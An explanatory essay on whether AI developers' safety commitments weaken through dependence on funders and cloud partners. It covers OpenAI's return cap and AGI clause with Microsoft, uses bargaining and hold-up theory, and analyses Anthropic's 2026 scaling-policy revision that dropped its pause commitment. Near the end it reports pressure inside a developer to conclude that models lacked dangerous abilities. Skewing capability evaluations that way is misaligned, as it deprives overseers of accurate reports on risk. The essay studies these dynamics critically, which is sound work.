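# Do Safety Commitments Erode When an AI Developer Depends on One Partner?

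## Protective terms, dependence and outside options

Several developers of advanced artificial intelligence have accepted rules that protect a public mission at some cost to their own business, and have later loosened or dropped many of them. OpenAI is the clearest example. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019).

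Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI had said that later investors would get different caps, so the cap of 100 times the investment did not apply to Microsoft. The deal also limited what Microsoft could license. In announcing it, OpenAI (2019) described licensing only "some of our pre-AGI technologies", which excluded AGI.

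Neither the caps on returns nor the AGI limit remains in force. Since a reorganization in October 2025, all owners of the for-profit company have held ordinary stock that grows in value with the business, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Information had already reported that the company would remove the caps. In April 2026, the two companies amended their contract so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The programmer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took that phrase to mean that the AGI limit had ended.

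Microsoft may have got what it wanted because OpenAI could not do without it, but the details fit that explanation only loosely. Removing the caps helped every investor, not just Microsoft. The April 2026 amendment also worked against Microsoft in some ways, ending the exclusivity of its license and putting a ceiling on its income from OpenAI. OpenAI had other backers, too. Two months before that amendment, its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) had announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank.

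### Why a mission needs a rich partner

Training and running large AI models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips working together in data centers. People in the industry call this resource compute. OpenAI gave the need for it as the reason for its 2019 reorganization: the most impressive systems used the most computing power, and keeping up would cost billions of dollars. It considered paying its own way by building a product, and decided against that because it "would mean changing our focus". (ChatGPT came three years later.)

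The sums have since grown beyond what any donor could supply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, also found at least $475 billion of promised future cloud purchases in the company's stock-market filing. The legal scholar Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that this need for capital pushes every leading developer toward profit, whatever its legal form. Her argument concerns money in general, and a company can need a great deal of money while still being free to choose who provides it.

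Developers come to depend on one partner because of how these deals work. Only a few companies own large enough data centers, and the same companies have cash to invest. In 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes how the cloud company invests in the developer, which must then spend a large part of the investment on that company's cloud. Some of the agreements also include exclusivity terms. The developer's engineers fit their software to the partner's machines, which makes switching later slow and expensive even where the contract allows it.

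In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded, and Microsoft conceded, that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. Microsoft had little formal say, with no board seat and votes that covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. But by 2025 it had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and had for years been its exclusive supplier of compute. The CMA reasoned that a company can depend so heavily on one investor's money that the dependence itself gives the investor influence. It also found that control over compute let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI.

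The CMA's findings are the best official evidence that OpenAI depended on Microsoft, but they are far from settling whether that dependence eroded safety commitments. The CMA did not find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and it listed occasions on which OpenAI went against Microsoft's interests, such as finding new investors. It was also examining commercial policy. Evidence that Microsoft *could* press OpenAI does not show that it pressed for the end of the cap or the AGI limit, and the CMA cut most of its concrete examples from the published text at the companies' request. The CMA also judged that OpenAI's reliance had already fallen by January 2025, after a $6.6 billion funding round and a loosening of Microsoft's exclusivity.

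### Outside options and the cost of waiting

Most of the vocabulary here comes from the study of bargaining, and a small example illustrates nearly all of it. A baker rents a shop and pays the landlord a share of her revenue. The lease requires her to close at 8 p.m. so that the neighbors can sleep.

The closing time is a *protective term*, meaning a clause, rule or public promise meant to protect the mission or the public at some commercial cost to those who made it. The baker is the *committed party* because she has to keep it. The landlord is the *partner*, which in the AI cases is a funder, cloud provider, owner or customer. The neighbors are the *beneficiaries*. They did not sign the lease, and nobody needs their consent to change it.

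Suppose the landlord now wants the shop open until midnight. How firmly the baker can refuse depends on her *outside option*, which is what she would get by ending the talks and dealing with someone else. She can refuse firmly if there is an empty shop around the corner at the same rent, but much less firmly if the nearest one is across town at double the rent. Her *disagreement payoff* is what she gets while the talks continue without a deal. She can be patient if the shop keeps trading in the meantime, but if the old lease has lapsed and the shop is closed, she can hold out only as long as her savings last. The two are easy to confuse, and one can be strong while the other is weak. For example, a company may have good alternatives a year from now but only enough cash for three months.

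Economists use *hold-up* to mean demanding better terms from a party that has already made investments it cannot use elsewhere. For example, if a tenant builds a brick oven into the wall, her landlord can ask for more than before because he knows she cannot take it with her. Tuning software to one company's chips can expose a developer to similar demands from that company.

Anthropic's position in late 2026 shows why a company's bargaining strength can be hard to judge. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, enough to hold out through a very long negotiation. It also had several large backers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, whose stake Fortune (2026) put at about 14 percent, with a contractual ceiling of 15 percent. But Kahn points out that Anthropic had to pay for much of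 its $475 billion of computing however little its customers used. Obligations of that size would shorten the time it could hold out if its sales faltered.

### Who has to agree to a change

A contract with a partner changes only when both sides sign, which is called a *renegotiation*. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated the *AGI clause*, which tied Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI, first to revise it and then to end it. When a protective term weakens this way, it makes sense to ask what the committed party got in return and what it would have lost by refusing.

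A company can change a policy it wrote for itself without anyone else's consent, which makes the change a *unilateral revision*. The main examples are changes to *scaling policies*, a developer's published rules on which safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. A partner may still pressure the company in private, but the company doesn't need the partner's consent. So if scaling policies weaken about as readily as contracts do, partners' leverage is probably not the main cause.

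Promises to governments and the public vary widely in how binding they are. The safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in July 2023 were voluntary. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, however, had leverage over OpenAI because they oversee nonprofits and could have fought its 2025 reorganization. The talks lasted nearly a year. The resulting agreements included safety commitments, among them a veto for the nonprofit over new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

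The *return cap*, a limit on the total profit an investor may take, does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. OpenAI negotiated it as a contract term with each investor separately, but also promised it publicly. The investors who agreed to the cap stood to gain from its removal. OpenAI also allowed for changes, writing in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

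A company's legal form can also carry a commitment. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds a third consideration, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors still decide how to balance these considerations, so the duty to weigh them rules out much less than a numerical cap does.

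### A test for erosion

Companies rarely say that they are weakening a promise. They call the change a clarification or simplification, though the new version is often longer than the old one. *Erosion* here means a net weakening of a protective term over successive versions. We can detect it by comparing five features of two versions: what triggers the term, what it obliges the company to do, who decides, who verifies the facts, and what happens on a breach.

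Take an invented clause. In its first version, a developer promises that if its own staff find that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, it will not release the model until its nonprofit board approves. If it breaks the promise, it pays $100 million to a public health fund. A year later it publishes a second version:

| Feature | First version | Second version | Change |
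|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can guide a novice | The same, but only if no rival sells a comparable model | Weaker |
| Obligation | No release without approval | Release after adding safeguards | Weaker |
| Decider | Nonprofit board | Chief executive | Weaker |
| Verifier | The developer's own staff | An outside laboratory, which publishes its results | Stronger |
| Penalty | $100 million | $100 million | None |

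The developer could truthfully announce that it had introduced independent testing. To judge whether the clause has eroded, it is better to compare what each version forbids in a given situation than to count rows, since one strong feature can matter more than three weak ones. If a rival already sells a dangerous model, only the first version still blocks release. If the developer's staff are tempted to make their test results look better than they are, the second version is safer because the testing is independent. Whether the clause has eroded on balance depends on which situation is more likely. Since rivals in the industry usually trail one another by months, the loophole about rivals looks like the bigger change.

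Real revisions can be just as mixed. When OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration that it had reached AGI. This strengthened verification under the contract's AGI clause, because OpenAI's word alone would no longer be enough. But the same revision extended Microsoft's rights through 2032 and to models built after AGI, which gave Microsoft much of what the clause had withheld.

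Erosion is a finding about direction, not about blame. A term can weaken because it was badly drafted in the first place.

### The cases and the competing explanations

The AI cases run from 2014 to the present.

| Dates | Protective term | Who must agree to a change |
|---|---|---|
| From 2014 | Ethics board that DeepMind sought when Google bought it | Google, as owner |
| 2018 to 2025 | Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons | Google alone |
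| 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's return cap | OpenAI and its investors, with state attorneys general able to object |
| 2019 to 2026 | AGI clause | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| From 2023 | Scaling policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Each company alone |
| From 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | No formal consent needed |
| From 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit | No formal consent needed |
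| From 2025 | OpenAI's safety commitments to California and Delaware | The attorneys general |

Loans, public concessions and company takeovers add a longer record from outside AI, with partners and protective terms of their own.

There are four competing explanations for the revisions, which the baker's closing time can illustrate. She may give it up because of *dependence*, since the landlord insists and she can't take her built-in oven elsewhere. If dependence is the usual cause, terms should weaken most when a partner's leverage is greatest and hold better once the committed party has other options. Or she may give it up because of *competition*, since a bakery across the street has started selling until midnight and she is losing customers. If competition is the usual cause, developers should loosen their terms at about the same time as their rivals, whoever funds them.

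*Learning* is a more innocent reason. The baker may discover that the neighbors sleep through the evening trade but the flour truck wakes them at five in the morning, so she replaces her rule with a better one. We would expect revisions of this kind to follow evidence about how a term works, and some of them to make it stricter. The last explanation is the *shared interest* of the signatories. Baker and landlord both earn more from a later closing time, so neither has to force the other, and all the harm falls on the neighbors, who have no say in the agreement. In such cases, a stronger outside option for the baker would not have saved the term, because she also wanted it gone.

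## The case that dependence on one partner erodes terms

Sociologists and economists have each built theories around positions like the baker's, in which one side gives way because it needs the other more.

The sociologist Richard Emerson wrote in 1962 that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other controls, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. He equated one party's power with the other's dependence, so a landlord has power over a baker who rents his shop exactly to the extent that she depends on him. Dependence can be mutual. If nobody else would rent the shop, the landlord needs the baker too, and neither can push the other very far.

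Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this thinking to organizations in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*, the founding text of resource dependence theory. In their account, a supplier's power over an organization depends on how badly the organization needs the resource, how much say the supplier has over its use, and how few other suppliers exist. A developer that gets both its capital and its compute from one cloud company is highly dependent by all three measures. The supplier doesn't have to make threats, because managers know whose support they need and avoid anything that might jeopardize it. The CMA reasoned in much the same way about OpenAI and Microsoft.

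The theory is plausible but hard to test, because a manager who concedes before anyone asks leaves little evidence. Bargaining theory is narrower but makes more specific predictions about who concedes, how much, and when.

### Why patience matters

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution to a bargaining problem in 1950. Two parties can share 100 if they agree, and each gets a disagreement payoff if they don't. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes (u1 − q1) × (u2 − q2), where u1 and u2 are the final payoffs and q1 and q2 are the disagreement payoffs. When both sides just want more money, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever is left. If both have disagreement payoffs of zero, they get 50 each. If the partner would earn 20 during a standoff and the developer would earn nothing, the partner gets 60, which is its 20 plus half of the remaining 80.

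Nash derived this from general conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, and did not model the negotiation itself. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled it as two sides taking turns making offers, where each refusal delays any deal. A number d between 0 and 1 measures each side's patience. If d is 0.8, a deal one round from now is worth 80 percent of the same deal today.

Suppose a developer short of cash has d1 = 0.8 and its partner has d2 = 0.95. Let x be the developer's share when it makes the offer, and y its share when the partner does. When the partner offers, it needs to give the developer only 80 percent of what the developer would get by waiting a round, so y = 0.8x. When the developer offers, it must give the partner 95 percent of what the partner would get by waiting, so 1 − x = 0.95(1 − y). Solving the two equations gives x = 0.05/0.24, or about 21 percent.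 In general, whoever proposes first gets (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2), where d1 is the proposer's value and d2 is the other side's.

The developer gets about a fifth even with the advantage of making the first offer, and 17 percent if the partner makes it instead. If the developer were as patient as its partner, with both discount factors at 0.95, it would get 51 percent when making the first offer.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) survey this model and related ones in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. They show that the advantage of moving first fades as the time between offers shrinks. The split then depends on the two sides' relative impatience, and they write that "it always pays to be more patient." With very short gaps between offers, the developer in this example would get about 19 percent.

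In a harsher version of the main model, each side loses a fixed sum for every round without a deal. This is arguably closer to the position of a company with monthly payroll and computing bills. If the developer loses 5 per round and the partner loses 1, the partner takes everything when it makes the first offer and all but 1 when it doesn't. This result is hard to take literally, because a tiny change in costs can flip it. But in both versions, the side that loses more by waiting does badly, however valuable its contribution to the venture.

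People bargain less ruthlessly than the formula predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports a laboratory test in which players had unequal patience. Learning and fairness shaped the outcome alongside rational calculation, and players tended to refuse offers that seemed unfair. Companies with boards and shareholders may care less about fairness than students do, but 21 percent is still better read as a tendency than as a forecast. The basic model also has both sides settling immediately, so it can't explain real talks that last for months. Economists usually attribute such delays to one side hiding information from the other.

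### When an alternative helps

In the most common model of bargaining, having a better alternative often makes no difference to the deal a party gets.

Two equally patient parties with no outside options would split 100 evenly. If the partner has an outside option worth 40, a naive use of Nash's rule treats the 40 as a disagreement payoff and gives the partner 40 plus half of the remaining 60, for a total of 70. But the partner can collect the 40 only by leaving, and it would not give up 50 to do that. The developer can therefore ignore the threat, and the split stays even. If the option is worth 60, the threat is credible and the developer has to match the option. The partner then gets exactly 60, because matching the option is enough to keep it from leaving. Economists call this the outside-option principle. If both sides have options better than their share of the deal, there is no deal.

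Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, uses a house sale to illustrate the difference between a disagreement payoff and an outside option. The owner's benefit from living in the house while she bargains is a disagreement payoff, and it raises the price she can get. A rival buyer's bid is an outside option, and it helps her only if it is higher than the price she would have got anyway.

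Wickelgren's legal examples come closer to protective terms, since they concern what it costs to buy out a promise. In a simplified version of a 1962 Oklahoma case, a mining company has promised a farmer to restore the topsoil on his land. The work would cost the company $30,000 and is worth only $8,000 to him. Wickelgren argues that the farmer would get just $8,000 for releasing the company from its promise, rather than the $19,000 that would split the difference. Once the company offers $8,000, the farmer gains nothing by insisting on the work, and the company loses nothing by waiting. When the promise is a continuing one, such as a long-term coal contract, the supplier earns its profit every month while the customer asks to be released, so it can hold out for a share of what the customer would save.

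By this logic, a protective term gives its holder more leverage if it does some good every day that talks continue than if it takes effect at a single future event. OpenAI's AGI clause looks closer to the second kind.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested whether bargainers follow the outside-option principle or split the difference. Their subjects were students at the London School of Economics who had never studied bargaining theory. Pairs took turns proposing how to divide £7, which shrank with delay, and one member of each pair could leave with an outside option of nothing, £2 or £4. Splitting the difference would give that player £3.50, £4.50 and £5.50 respectively. Under the outside-option principle, the £2 option should change nothing and the £4 option should raise that player's share to about £4. Agreements clustered near an even split for the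 two smaller options and near £4 for the largest.

Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, later replicated the result with more extreme options. They also had some players earn their options in a contest, to see whether people would treat an option they had worked for as more of an entitlement. Earning the options made no difference, and only options better than the expected share changed the split. But players who made the opening offer did better if they had earned the larger contribution to the joint pot, even though the standard theory treats money already in the pot as irrelevant. A partner that has paid for most of a developer's data centers might likewise get more than its bargaining position alone would justify.

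The principle holds when a party must hear the other side's offer before leaving, as in most face-to-face negotiation. Binmore and colleagues note that if a party can make an offer, hear a refusal and leave at once, as over the telephone, then "final offers" sometimes work. The principle also assumes that the cost of delay pushes the two sides to agree. If they mainly fear that some outside event will prevent a deal, what each would be left with afterwards counts as a disagreement payoff, and an alternative worth 40 does raise the partner's share to 70.

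Where the principle holds, running out of money can weaken a party more than lacking alternatives does. The table applies Rubinstein's model to a developer that makes the first offer to a partner with patience of 0.95.

| Developer's position | Share with no alternative | Share with an alternative worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ample cash (d1 = 0.95) | 51 | 51 |
| Short of cash (d1 = 0.8) | 21 | 43 |

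A developer with ample cash loses nothing by having no alternative partner. A developer that runs short of cash loses 30 points, but having an alternative recovers 22 of them. An alternative therefore protects a developer that can't afford to wait, but only if it can switch before its cash runs out.

To judge a developer's bargaining strength on the day it signed, it is more useful to know how many months it could have gone without signing, and how quickly one of its other backers could have stepped in, than to have a list of those backers, which reveals little.

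### How a strong position becomes a weak one

Bargaining models explain who does well in a negotiation. But a protective term erodes only if the party that was strong enough to win it later becomes too weak to keep it. The theory of hold-up explains how that can happen.

According to Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that the trouble starts with investments that are worth much more inside a relationship than outside it, such as the baker's built-in oven. The two sides can then fight over the appropriable quasi-rent, which is the gap between what the relationship is worth to them and what they could get elsewhere. One way to do this is to spend money on an alternative mainly for leverage, which Morita and Servatka (2014) treat as an important form of opportunism within such relationships.

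In *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, Watson describes an inventor who can improve a product that only one manufacturer can make. The product earns 10 with the improvement and 2 without it. If the two bargain afterwards and split the proceeds evenly, the inventor gets 5 with the improvement and 1 without. The improvement adds 8 to the total but only 4 to her income, so she won't make it if it costs 6, even though the total gain exceeds the cost.

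The two sides can sign a contract first, but contracts leave gaps. In *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, Klein (2009) argues that contractual protections are always incomplete, because no contract can cover every future event or define all of the performance in a way that a court could enforce. The best-known example is the agreement under which Fisher Body built car bodies for General Motors. Fisher had to invest in plants to serve General Motors and feared that General Motors would switch suppliers, so the contract made the arrangement exclusive and set prices at cost plus a margin. In Klein's account, demand for closed bodies then soared, and Fisher took advantage of the contract by running up costs that General Motors had to cover. The economist Ronald Coase disputed that history.

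Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner of the asset in question decides what happens, which makes ownership a source of bargaining power. For example, a cloud company that owns the data centers decides who gets the spare capacity. Hart and John Moore added in 1988 that parties who know they will renegotiate once the future becomes clear will take that into account from the start and invest less than they should.

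A developer with a signed contract can safely refuse to change it as long as the developer needs only what the contract promises. Once its need for compute outgrows the contract, the developer has to ask the partner for more, and the partner can ask it to give up a protective term in return. AI developers have been in that position repeatedly, because each generation of models has needed far more computing than the last.

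Hold-up can be avoided. Edlin and Reichelstein show that a simple fixed-price contract, with ordinary court remedies for breach, is sometimes enough to encourage the right investments. Watson shows that expectations can also protect a contract. Suppose the inventor and the manufacturer agree in advance on a price of 9, payable when the product launches. Once the inventor has improved the product, the manufacturer would like to renegotiate the price and get 5 instead of 1. But if both expect the manufacturer to launch on the old terms whenever talks fail, it has no reason to wait, and the price holds. If both instead expect to renegotiate the price, they end up with an even split. For expectations to protect the contract, carrying it out must be nearly as valuable as any new deal, a condition that is hard to meet when a developer needs several times as much compute as the old contract provides.

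The partner can be vulnerable as well. A cloud company that builds data centers to one developer's specifications may struggle to rent them to anyone else at the same price. One common protection is a "take or pay" contract, which obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the service. Macleod and Malcomson (1993), in *Investments, Holdup, and the Form of Market Contracts*, show how such terms can arise when only one side makes the specialized investment. Emerson's point about mutual dependence applies here, and the dependence view has to compare how much each side would lose from a break.

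### Terms that move in steps

Most contracts don't change every time one side's fortunes do. In the theory of limited commitment, which covers agreements that either side can abandon, the terms stay the same until one side would rather leave.

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, developed the idea for a firm and a worker who can both walk away. The worker wants a steady wage, and the firm can afford to provide one. The best contract that neither side will break keeps the wage constant as long as both prefer it to leaving. When one of them would do better elsewhere, the wage moves just enough to keep that side from leaving, then stays at the new level.

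We can apply the same rule to a partner and a developer sharing 100 if we treat each outside option as a share of that total. The partner starts with 40. Its outside option is worth 30, 50, 45 and 60 in the first four rounds, while the developer's alternatives are too poor to matter. In the fifth round, the developer gets an offer worth 55.

| Round | Partner's option | Developer's option | Partner's share | Developer's share |
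|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Below its share | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | Below its share | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 45 | Below its share | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | Below its share | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 45 or less | 55 | 45 | 55 |

In the third round the partner's option falls back to 45, but its share stays at 50. The developer can't recover the points it lost because it has no better alternative. The process therefore works like a ratchet, in which a brief improvement in the partner's option raises its share even after the option worsens again. The share moves back only when the developer gets an outside offer of 55, and only because the partner's option has by then dropped to 45 or less. If the partner could still get 60 elsewhere, the two would need 115 between them to stay together, so they would part.

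Switching costs make the ratchet harder to reverse. In the fuller model in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007), each side compares the contract with its outside option minus the cost of leaving. If moving to another cloud would cost the developer 20, an outside offer of 55 is worth only 35 to it. That is less than the 40 it already has, so the terms don't change in the fifth round.

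They report that evidence from labor markets generally supports a version of the model in which workers can leave, firms keep their word, and wages can rise but never fall. Terms stay steady in the model mainly because workers can't save or borrow to get through bad times, so applying it to AI companies takes some care. MacLeod and Malcomson find a similar pattern for a different reason. In their model, switching is costly and fixed prices encourage investment, so the two sides leave the price alone for long periods and then renegotiate it, sometimes by small amounts. Their reasoning fits a cloud contract better, and it can be checked outside AI against the records of loans and takeovers.

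If this is how protective terms erode, the partner's strength at the time of a revision matters more than its average strength over the relationship. A term may also stay weak long after the shortage that weakened it has passed. Someone looking only at the third round would see a partner with a mediocre alternative and a generous contract, and might wrongly conclude that leverage had not shaped the contract.

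### Why pay with a protective term?

So far the theory explains why a weak party ends up with a smaller share. The weakest point in the dependence view is that it does not explain why the loss should fall on safety. A partner with leverage could instead ask for a higher price, more stock or a larger cut of revenue, any of which most investors would welcome.

Suppose a protective term is worth 30 to the developer, and removing it is worth 20 to the partner. The partner's position now lets it demand another 20. If the developer can hand over 20 in revenue, it will do so to keep the term, since losing 20 is better than losing 30, and the partner will accept because both options are worth the same to it. The developer is then poorer, but its mission is intact. If the developer has only 5 in revenue left to give, the partner will ask for the term instead, and the developer will lose 30 to give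 the partner 20.

Now suppose that the term is worth only 10 to the developer, while removing it is worth 20 to the partner. Both sides gain from trading it away for something between 10 and 20, even if the developer is the stronger of the two. Under this shared-interest explanation, the term is lost either way, and leverage affects only how much the developer gets in return. Dependence therefore explains the loss only if the party that made the commitment values the term more than its partner values removing it, and has nothing else to offer.

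Even a developer with a high valuation can soon run out of things to offer a partner. If it is seeking money, it has no cash to spare, and it may already have promised a share of its revenue to earlier backers. Issuing new stock dilutes the existing owners, and a nonprofit that has to keep control can give up only a limited number of votes. Exclusive rights are valuable to a cloud company, but granting them closes off the developer's other options and makes its next negotiation harder.

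Some protective terms limit what a partner gets from the deal, and it is fairly clear that dependence would erode these. A developer that has to offer investors more money will eventually run into its return cap. A limit on licensing restricts the partner's access to the technology, which is the other thing it wants. The case is weaker for rules about testing models for dangerous abilities. Loosening such a rule might speed up a product launch, but a cloud company could get most of what it would gain more simply by charging a higher price, and an accident could hurt its reputation as well as the developer's.

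Impatience is another reason, and perhaps the best one. Many protective terms place no burden on the partner now but might place a heavy one on it in the distant future. Suppose a right will be worth 100 to whoever holds it ten rounds from now. It is worth about 11 today to a developer with patience of 0.8, and about 60 to a partner with patience of 0.95. A developer that is desperate for cash will sell such a right for a small sum, though it would have kept the right if it had been able to wait. A shortage of money therefore weakens the developer's bargaining position and also makes distant safeguards seem like the least valuable things it owns.

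That argument assumes the developer judges the distant future by its present needs. Managers who expect the shortage to end soon should value the right more highly, and a careful board might refuse to sell it at all. Whether or not cash is short, negotiators may also undervalue a term because much of the harm from losing it falls on beneficiaries who are not present. The less the negotiators care about those beneficiaries, the less pressure the partner needs to apply, and the less dependence explains the outcome.

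### What would count against this view

If dependence drives the revisions, we would expect terms to weaken when a developer is close to running out of money, when it needs something its contract doesn't already guarantee, or when its partner has just gained a better alternative. The developer would drop terms that this particular partner wanted removed, and would get little in return beyond continued supply. Terms would stay the same for long periods, then change just enough to keep the partner from leaving.

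Weakened terms may not recover even when the developer has ample cash and other suppliers. A developer that regains bargaining power will take back what it values most, which may be revenue or the freedom to use other clouds rather than the old safeguard. So failure to restore a lost term is weak evidence against the dependence view, while further weakening after the developer has become strong is much better evidence.

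The argument would also be much weaker if rules no partner cares about eroded as quickly as rules that cost a partner money, or if the partner gave up as much as it received, which would look more like an ordinary trade than pressure. Minutes or emails showing that the developer's executives proposed the change for their own reasons would settle an individual case more firmly than any inference from timing, though companies seldom publish them.

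The evidence most often available is the timing of changes to a developer's safety terms, which can mislead. When a rival releases a stronger model, a developer needs more compute to catch up, which makes it more dependent on whoever sells compute. Competition and dependence then peak together, and either could explain a revision made at that time. The most useful cases are those where only one of them changes, such as when a developer adds a second and third supplier while its rivals keep racing. If its terms keep weakening at the same rate, dependence on one partner was not the cause.

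## The case that competition and experience drive the revisions

No partner has to approve changes to Anthropic's scaling policy, so it is a good place to look for causes other than a partner's leverage. In February 2026, the company published version 3.0, which dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The two main reasons its leaders gave were that a careful developer that stops alone falls behind careless ones, and that some of the old rules had worked badly.

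### Why a lone promise is hard to keep

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a costly safeguard, such as months of testing before a release. Their payoffs depend on who keeps it.

| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A drops | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A earns more by dropping the safeguard whatever B does: 4 instead of 3 if B keeps it, and 2 instead of 0 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both drop it and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both kept it.

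Now suppose A promises to keep its safeguard no matter what. If B believes this, B drops its own and collects 4, leaving A with 0. The unconditional promise therefore doesn't restrain B, and A is constantly tempted to break it because it would gain 2 by doing so.

A does better by promising to keep the safeguard as long as B does. If A can see what B is doing and respond at once, B can no longer get 4. It has to choose between 3 and 2, so it keeps the safeguard.

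In practice, A needs time to notice. Suppose the game repeats, and A permanently drops its safeguard k rounds after B starts cheating. B then gets 4 in each of those k rounds and 2 in every later one, instead of a steady 3. If d is the measure of patience from the bargaining models, cheating is worth the same to B as a steady payoff of 4 − 2dᵏ, which is no better than 3 as long as dᵏ is at least one half. A developer with patience of 0.95 will therefore keep its word if its rival would notice within 13 rounds, while a developer short of cash, with patience of 0.8, will keep its word only if its rival would notice within three.

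The outcome also depends on where the two developers start. If both have a safeguard and each promises to keep it until the other drops it, they can stay at 3 each. If neither has it and each promises to adopt it only once the other has, they may wait for each other indefinitely, at 2 each.

### Anthropic's argument from competition

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The old policy committed the company to keep its own models' risks acceptably low whatever other developers did, but the danger to the public depends on every developer. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments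 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

In the game, the payoffs belong to the developers, but Anthropic argues that the public also loses when a careful developer falls behind. That is true only if the developer is more careful than whoever would overtake it, and stays more careful after loosening its rules.

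Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also contains conditional promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that case and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. If just one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

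These promises depend on facts that are hard to observe. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a company struggles to learn even how capable its competitors' models are, especially models used only internally. A condition about *all* competitors is also demanding. If each of five competitors independently has a 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is 59 percent.

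In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI point out that the revision also reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals lagged. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every developer copied the new version, they could end up waiting for one another. Williams and Freund stress, however, that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

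Karnofsky doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma fits, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat one company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. We can represent such a rival by lowering B's payoff from 3 to 1 when both companies keep the safeguard. B now prefers that both drop it, so no conditional promise from A will persuade B to keep it. Only an outside rule would restrain B.

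### The argument from experience

Karnofsky says the revision was mainly about learning from design flaws. The old policy set thresholds that required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready once a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The company expected testing to reveal when a model had crossed the line, but Anthropic (2026) found the line far blurrier. Its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies were complete, more powerful models were available. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk.

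That uncertainty weakens the case for pausing to raise the alarm. Karnofsky expects that if a company paused without being able to demonstrate the danger, it would look deluded and governments would not act.

The old rules also created a bad incentive, because Anthropic might have had to stop developing new models if it declared that one had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

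Some of the requirements may have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a report from the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without something like a pause, potentially for years.

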